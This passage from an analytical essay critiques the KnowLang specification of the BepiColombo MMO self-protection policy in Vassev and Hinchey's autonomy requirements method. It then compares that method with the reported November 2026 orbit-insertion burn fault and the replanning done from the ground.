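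Even then, the second part may be false. The sample defines "at polar orbit" as true only while moving to polar orbit is the last action that MMO successfully performed. KnowLang counts only actions by the same object, and the sample does not specify whether the spacecraft as a whole or one of its parts closes the shades. If the spacecraft as a whole closes them, "at polar orbit" becomes false although MMO has not moved. Waiting for instructions from Earth also makes the state false, since the sample lists waiting as one of the spacecraft's own functions.

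The opposite error is also possible. If a propulsion module counts as the object that moves MMO up or down, "at polar orbit" stays true wherever the module takes MMO.

MMO can therefore reach the goal if the radiation falls and the spacecraft has taken no other action in the meantime, or if it repeats the move to polar orbit afterwards. The policy never specifies that move, though the reasoner might generate it. Shading alone cannot achieve the goal, even when it protects every instrument.

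This also undermines how the system learns. Hinchey and Vassev explain that the reasoner shifts probability away from actions that fail to achieve a policy's goal, so shading that works counts as a failure. If a burst of radiation happened to end during a manoeuvre, the reasoner might count the manoeuvre as a success.

Vassev's cloud example has a similar problem. Its goal requires the machine's last action to be transferring an application, but the policy closes the communication link after the transfer, which makes that condition false again.

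KnowLang does allow better definitions. In an example about electric vehicles, Hinchey and Vassev define the end of a route by comparing the current location with the destination. For MMO, an engineer could define "at polar orbit" by the measured orbit, within a tolerance. A new state, "instruments protected", could be true when the shades are closed and the vulnerable equipment is off. The goal would then be either low radiation or protected instruments.

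To confirm that a repaired policy works, a model checker would also need a description of what each action does. In PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, an engineer writes a condition followed by possible changes to the system's variables, each with a probability. A KnowLang mapping looks similar, but it ends with the name of an action, and its probability ranks that action against the alternatives without estimating whether it will lower the radiation. Hinchey and Vassev's definition of an action allows postconditions, which could specify the action's effects, but the MMO sample includes none.

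### Errors that need a spacecraft engineer

A specification can pass both kinds of check and still be wrong about the spacecraft or its surroundings. For example, the radiation metric uses sieverts, which measure the health effects of ionising radiation on people, but the objective concerns solar irradiation, the intensity of sunlight, which is usually measured in watts per square metre. If the metric recorded an accumulated dose, its value could never fall, and the goal could no longer be met once it passed 50.

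The arrival "altitude" also seems misnamed. It is probably a distance from the Sun, since Mercury's average distance is about 0.39 times Earth's. A spacecraft could be at that distance and still be far from Mercury, if the planet were on the other side of its orbit.

As in the scenario for the composite module, "turn off electronics" needs an exception for the computer, which also runs the reasoner. KnowLang constraints can forbid particular actions, but the sample does not use one here. The sample also has no action for turning the equipment back on.

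Moving up or down would barely reduce the sunlight reaching MMO. Sunlight's intensity falls with the square of the distance from the Sun, so MMO would have to move about 22 million kilometres farther out to lower a reading of 95 to 50 by distance alone. No change of orbit around Mercury could take it nearly that far. Mercury's shadow would help, but the policy does not direct MMO there.

Above all, MMO has no orbit control, as Vassev and Hinchey themselves say, and none of their four self-protection variants assigns an escape to MMO alone. They may have meant the composite module, but the policy belongs to MMO's own ontology. An engineer who knew the spacecraft would delete both moves. For readings of 90 and above, only the actions that the reasoner itself generates would then remain.

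## What can be made safe before launch

Vassev's main argument for planning ahead is that a system should have to invent its own responses as rarely as possible. A policy that leaves everything to generated actions goes against this argument.

### The argument for deciding in advance

A goals model can show several ways of reaching the same goal. Vassev wants engineers to compare these alternatives at design time and rank them by quality and by the constraints of the environment. If the alternatives supplied with the system work well, it can choose an action without complicated exchanges between its components.

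He accepts that engineers cannot identify every alternative in advance. Better options may appear once the system is running, and some prepared ones may become impractical. The system will then have to find, analyse and carry out a new alternative by itself, a process he calls "complex and error-prone". The more alternatives engineers explore beforehand, the less often the system should need to do this.

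The argument is plausible for a spacecraft. Before launch, engineers have simulators, colleagues to check their work and time to discard a bad idea. Onboard software may have only minutes, and it acts on whatever it finds. But the spacecraft can measure conditions that engineers could only estimate, and engineers must test every alternative they add. Vassev gives no figures comparing these drawbacks.

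ARE also limits what engineers can settle in advance, because some requirements become soft goals with no clear test and the reasoner can change its choices after launch.

### Testing a soft goal

Vassev and Hinchey propose a soft goal for MMO's resilience to solar radiation, under which the spacecraft should not take protective action when the radiation is "relatively low". This makes sense because a spacecraft that closes its shades too readily loses observations. But an engineer can't test whether MMO meets the goal without deciding what "relatively low" means.

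One option is to set the limit at 50, the threshold for "in high irradiation". A simulation could then supply readings below 50 and confirm that the shades stay open. A fixed limit would make the test clear, but it would turn the soft goal into an ordinary requirement.

The other option is to set a degree of satisfaction. Suppose MMO must avoid needless protection in 99% of cases. The engineer has to define what counts as a case, including the range of readings and the amount of sensor noise. About 300 independent simulated runs without a failure would then support the 99% figure with 95% confidence. A target of 99.9% would take about 3,000 such runs. Either result would apply at Mercury only if the simulated radiation resembled the radiation there.

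The probabilities in MMO's self-protection policy only rank actions, so they can't set the degree of resilience. This gap matters because Vassev and Hinchey describe resilience as closely related to safety.

### Checking choices that change in flight

The reasoner recalculates a policy's probabilities after every action, so a policy that engineers checked before launch may rank its actions differently a month later.

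The policy's conditions and its list of actions stay as written, however, so engineers can still check it by asking whether each action would be acceptable if the reasoner ranked it first. For example, if moving down could bring a spacecraft dangerously close to Mercury, initially rating that move 0.4 and the other 0.5 does not make the policy safe, because a few failures of the other move could reverse the order. PRISM can leave the choice open in its model and calculate the worst outcome.

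Generated actions are harder to check. With ten defined actions, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. A model checker doesn't have to examine each sequence separately, since many lead to the same state, but it needs a description of what every action does.

A simpler safeguard is a short list of prohibitions, such as never switching off attitude control during a burn. The reasoner would reject any sequence that broke one. Engineers can review such a list thoroughly, but it protects only against hazards that someone has thought of.

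For a manoeuvre that happens only once, they could also fix the probabilities at launch and lose little.

### What the applications show

Vassev and Hinchey's book aims to help engineers verify and validate autonomy requirements. Their 2013 paper suggests only that goals models can serve as a baseline for validating a system, and it lists adapting KnowLang to validate autonomy requirements as future work. In 2015, Vassev wrote that the formal model could support verification and validation, among other kinds of analysis.

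He describes the applications of ARE and KnowLang up to 2015 as proofs of concept. They include BepiColombo and three case studies from the ASCENS project, on Science Clouds, swarm robotics and electric mobility. This variety suggests that the checklist and the language are not tied to spacecraft. The BepiColombo and Science Clouds studies show in detail that the method's developers can derive goals, self-* objectives and policies from a description of a system.

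To test whether ARE makes a system safer, researchers could give the same mission description to two groups of engineers, one using ARE and one using its usual method, and compare the hazards each group finds and the time it takes. The 2013 paper makes no such comparison. It also doesn't run the BepiColombo policies, so it doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

### The arrival at Mercury

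BepiColombo's arrival on 21 November 2026 provides a well-documented fault to compare with the requirements published in the ARE case study. The arrival was not a test of ARE, because the case study was a proof of concept and its requirements didn't match the real hardware.

According to Emily B (2026), in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn*, the spacecraft fired four thrusters at 18:24 UTC, 635 kilometres above Mercury's surface. The burn should have lasted 37 minutes and put the spacecraft in a 58-hour orbit, but it ended after 77% of the planned change in velocity, and the spacecraft entered safe mode.

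The German technology site WinFuture reports in *BepiColombo meldet Probleme* (2026) that the burn lasted 28 minutes, or 76% of the planned time. The thrusters therefore seem to have pushed about as hard as expected until they stopped. It also reports that the fault occurred during a scheduled break in communications. Even with a working link, a signal would have taken about 20 minutes to travel to Earth and back.

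When contact resumed, controllers did not know whether BepiColombo was in orbit or had flown past Mercury. They could have corrected a missed capture, but the fuel required would have made a scientifically useful orbit difficult to reach. They confirmed capture at midnight UTC, more than five and a half hours after the burn began. The spacecraft was in a stable 75-hour orbit whose highest point was about 10,000 kilometres farther from Mercury than planned.

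According to WinFuture, the software glitch ESA found was a timing mismatch between the attitude-control software and the thruster control, which produced an unusually strong command. This explanation is still provisional, since Emily B reported on 2 December that ESA and Airbus were working to understand the fault fully. The spacecraft had dropped its transfer module in September and was using this software configuration in flight for the first time.

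### How far the requirements cover the fault

Although no self-* objective for orbit placement covers this fault by name, several of the requirements would have been relevant:

| Requirement | Relevance to the arrival | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the status, progress and feasibility of planned operations | Detecting that the burn has stopped early | How large a shortfall matters |
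| Be aware of velocity and of capture by Mercury | Finding out whether the spacecraft is in orbit | How to establish this without help from Earth |
| Self-capture | Braking into orbit | What to do after a partial burn |
| Self-scheduling | Starting the engines again | When a restart is safe |
| Adapt low-thrust trajectories to disturbances | Correcting the orbit later | Whether this extends to chemical burns |

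The monitoring requirement is the most useful of these because software that met it would have detected the shortfall. But the published KnowLang sample has no metric for a burn's progress, and its definition of "at polar orbit" depends only on whether the last successful action was a move to polar orbit.

If the software had counted the shortened burn as a success, that state would have been true and nothing would have indicated a problem. Counting it as a failure would have made the state false, even though the spacecraft was in a stable polar orbit. Either way, the reasoner would have had no information about the missing 23% of the braking.

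An engineer could add a metric for the measured change in velocity as a share of the planned change. The following state is an illustration and does not come from Vassev and Hinchey's specification:

`STATE BurnCutShort { MPO..Metric.BrakingShare.VALUE > 0 AND MPO..Metric.BrakingShare.VALUE < 0.95 AND NOT IS_PERFORMING(this.brake) }`

The first condition keeps the state false before the burn starts. On 21 November the metric would have been 0.77 once the thrusters stopped, so the state would have become true.

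Deciding what to do next is harder. The spacecraft could have restarted its thrusters to make up the missing nine minutes of braking, but it was moving away from the part of its path where braking works best. The fault was also in the software controlling the burn, so a restart might have triggered it again. Safe mode avoided that risk and gave engineers time to investigate.

A better KnowLang specification would not have prevented the fault itself. Vassev says ARE does not cover how a system performs its actions, and a timing mismatch would be in the code that performs them. Engineers would have to find it by testing the flight software in the configuration the spacecraft uses after separation.

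### Preparing for an effect without knowing its cause

Engineers had not foreseen the timing mismatch, but they had prepared for an interrupted burn. BepiColombo approached slowly, divided its descent into many burns, and had a safe mode for unexpected conditions. These precautions would also have helped if a valve or a sensor had stopped the burn.

A simple calculation shows how much the slow approach may have mattered. The speed `v` of a spacecraft in orbit at distance `r` from the planet's centre is given by:

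`v² = GM(2/r − 1/a)`

`GM` is the strength of the planet's gravity, about 22,032 km³/s² for Mercury, and `a` is half the orbit's longest diameter. At a height of 635 kilometres, a spacecraft in a 58-hour orbit travels at about 3,684 metres per second. Escape speed at that height is about 3,786 metres per second, and a spacecraft moving faster than that would escape Mercury's gravity.

If BepiColombo had skipped its final electric thrust and kept its relative speed of 1.84 kilometres per second after the flybys, Mercury's gravity would have accelerated it to about 4,209 metres per second at the same height. It would have needed to slow by 525 metres per second to reach the 58-hour orbit, and the first 423 (81%) would only have brought it down to escape speed. A burn that ended at 77% would therefore have left it flying past the planet.

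The calculation treats the burn as instantaneous. A real burn of that size would take hours with the same thrusters, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but the difference between the two approaches is large. A spacecraft that arrives at about escape speed needs a burn of only about 100 metres per second to reach the 58-hour orbit. Most of a partial burn then goes into shrinking the orbit, although a very short burn could leave it so wide that the Sun's gravity pulls the spacecraft away.

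ARE could express this kind of preparation, since engineers can also derive self-* objectives from constraints. Here the constraint would be that braking may stop at any moment, for any reason. The engineer would calculate the orbit that would result if braking stopped at each minute of the burn, then look for a way to reach the two planned orbits from there.

This would also make the resilience category easier to use. Engineers would list the possible effects of a disruption, such as loss of thrust, power or contact, whatever its cause, though the list might still be incomplete.

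### Replanning from the ground

People on Earth made the remaining decisions. In News.at's *Nächste Manöver von Merkur-Sonde "BepiColombo" stehen an* (2026), Frank Budnik, who is responsible for the mission's flight dynamics at ESA, says a software update would have been the cleanest solution, but the next manoeuvres came too soon for one. His team found another way to command the burns and was confident that the problem would not recur.

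Vassev anticipates this situation, in which a prepared option becomes impractical and someone has to find a new one after launch. Here, engineers on the ground found the new option, with several days to work and the manufacturer's help.

The original plan already contained many burns, so controllers could make up the shortfall by enlarging some of them without adding any. Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, quotes Budnik's explanation that fewer, longer burns would waste too much propellant through "gravity loss", the efficiency a spacecraft loses when it keeps firing away from the best point in its orbit. Scientific work was still due to start in April 2027.

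Safe mode could not have protected the spacecraft indefinitely. According to News.at, deputy flight director Christoph Steiger told the German news agency dpa that from 20 December Mercury would at times block the sunlight, leaving the spacecraft on battery power. A higher orbit means longer eclipses. If controllers failed to lower the orbit enough within about a month, they could in theory lose the spacecraft. Steiger said the mission was far from that point and had other options in its timeline. An autonomous spacecraft would need to account for the same deadline, because waiting for instructions is safe only until the eclipses outlast the battery.
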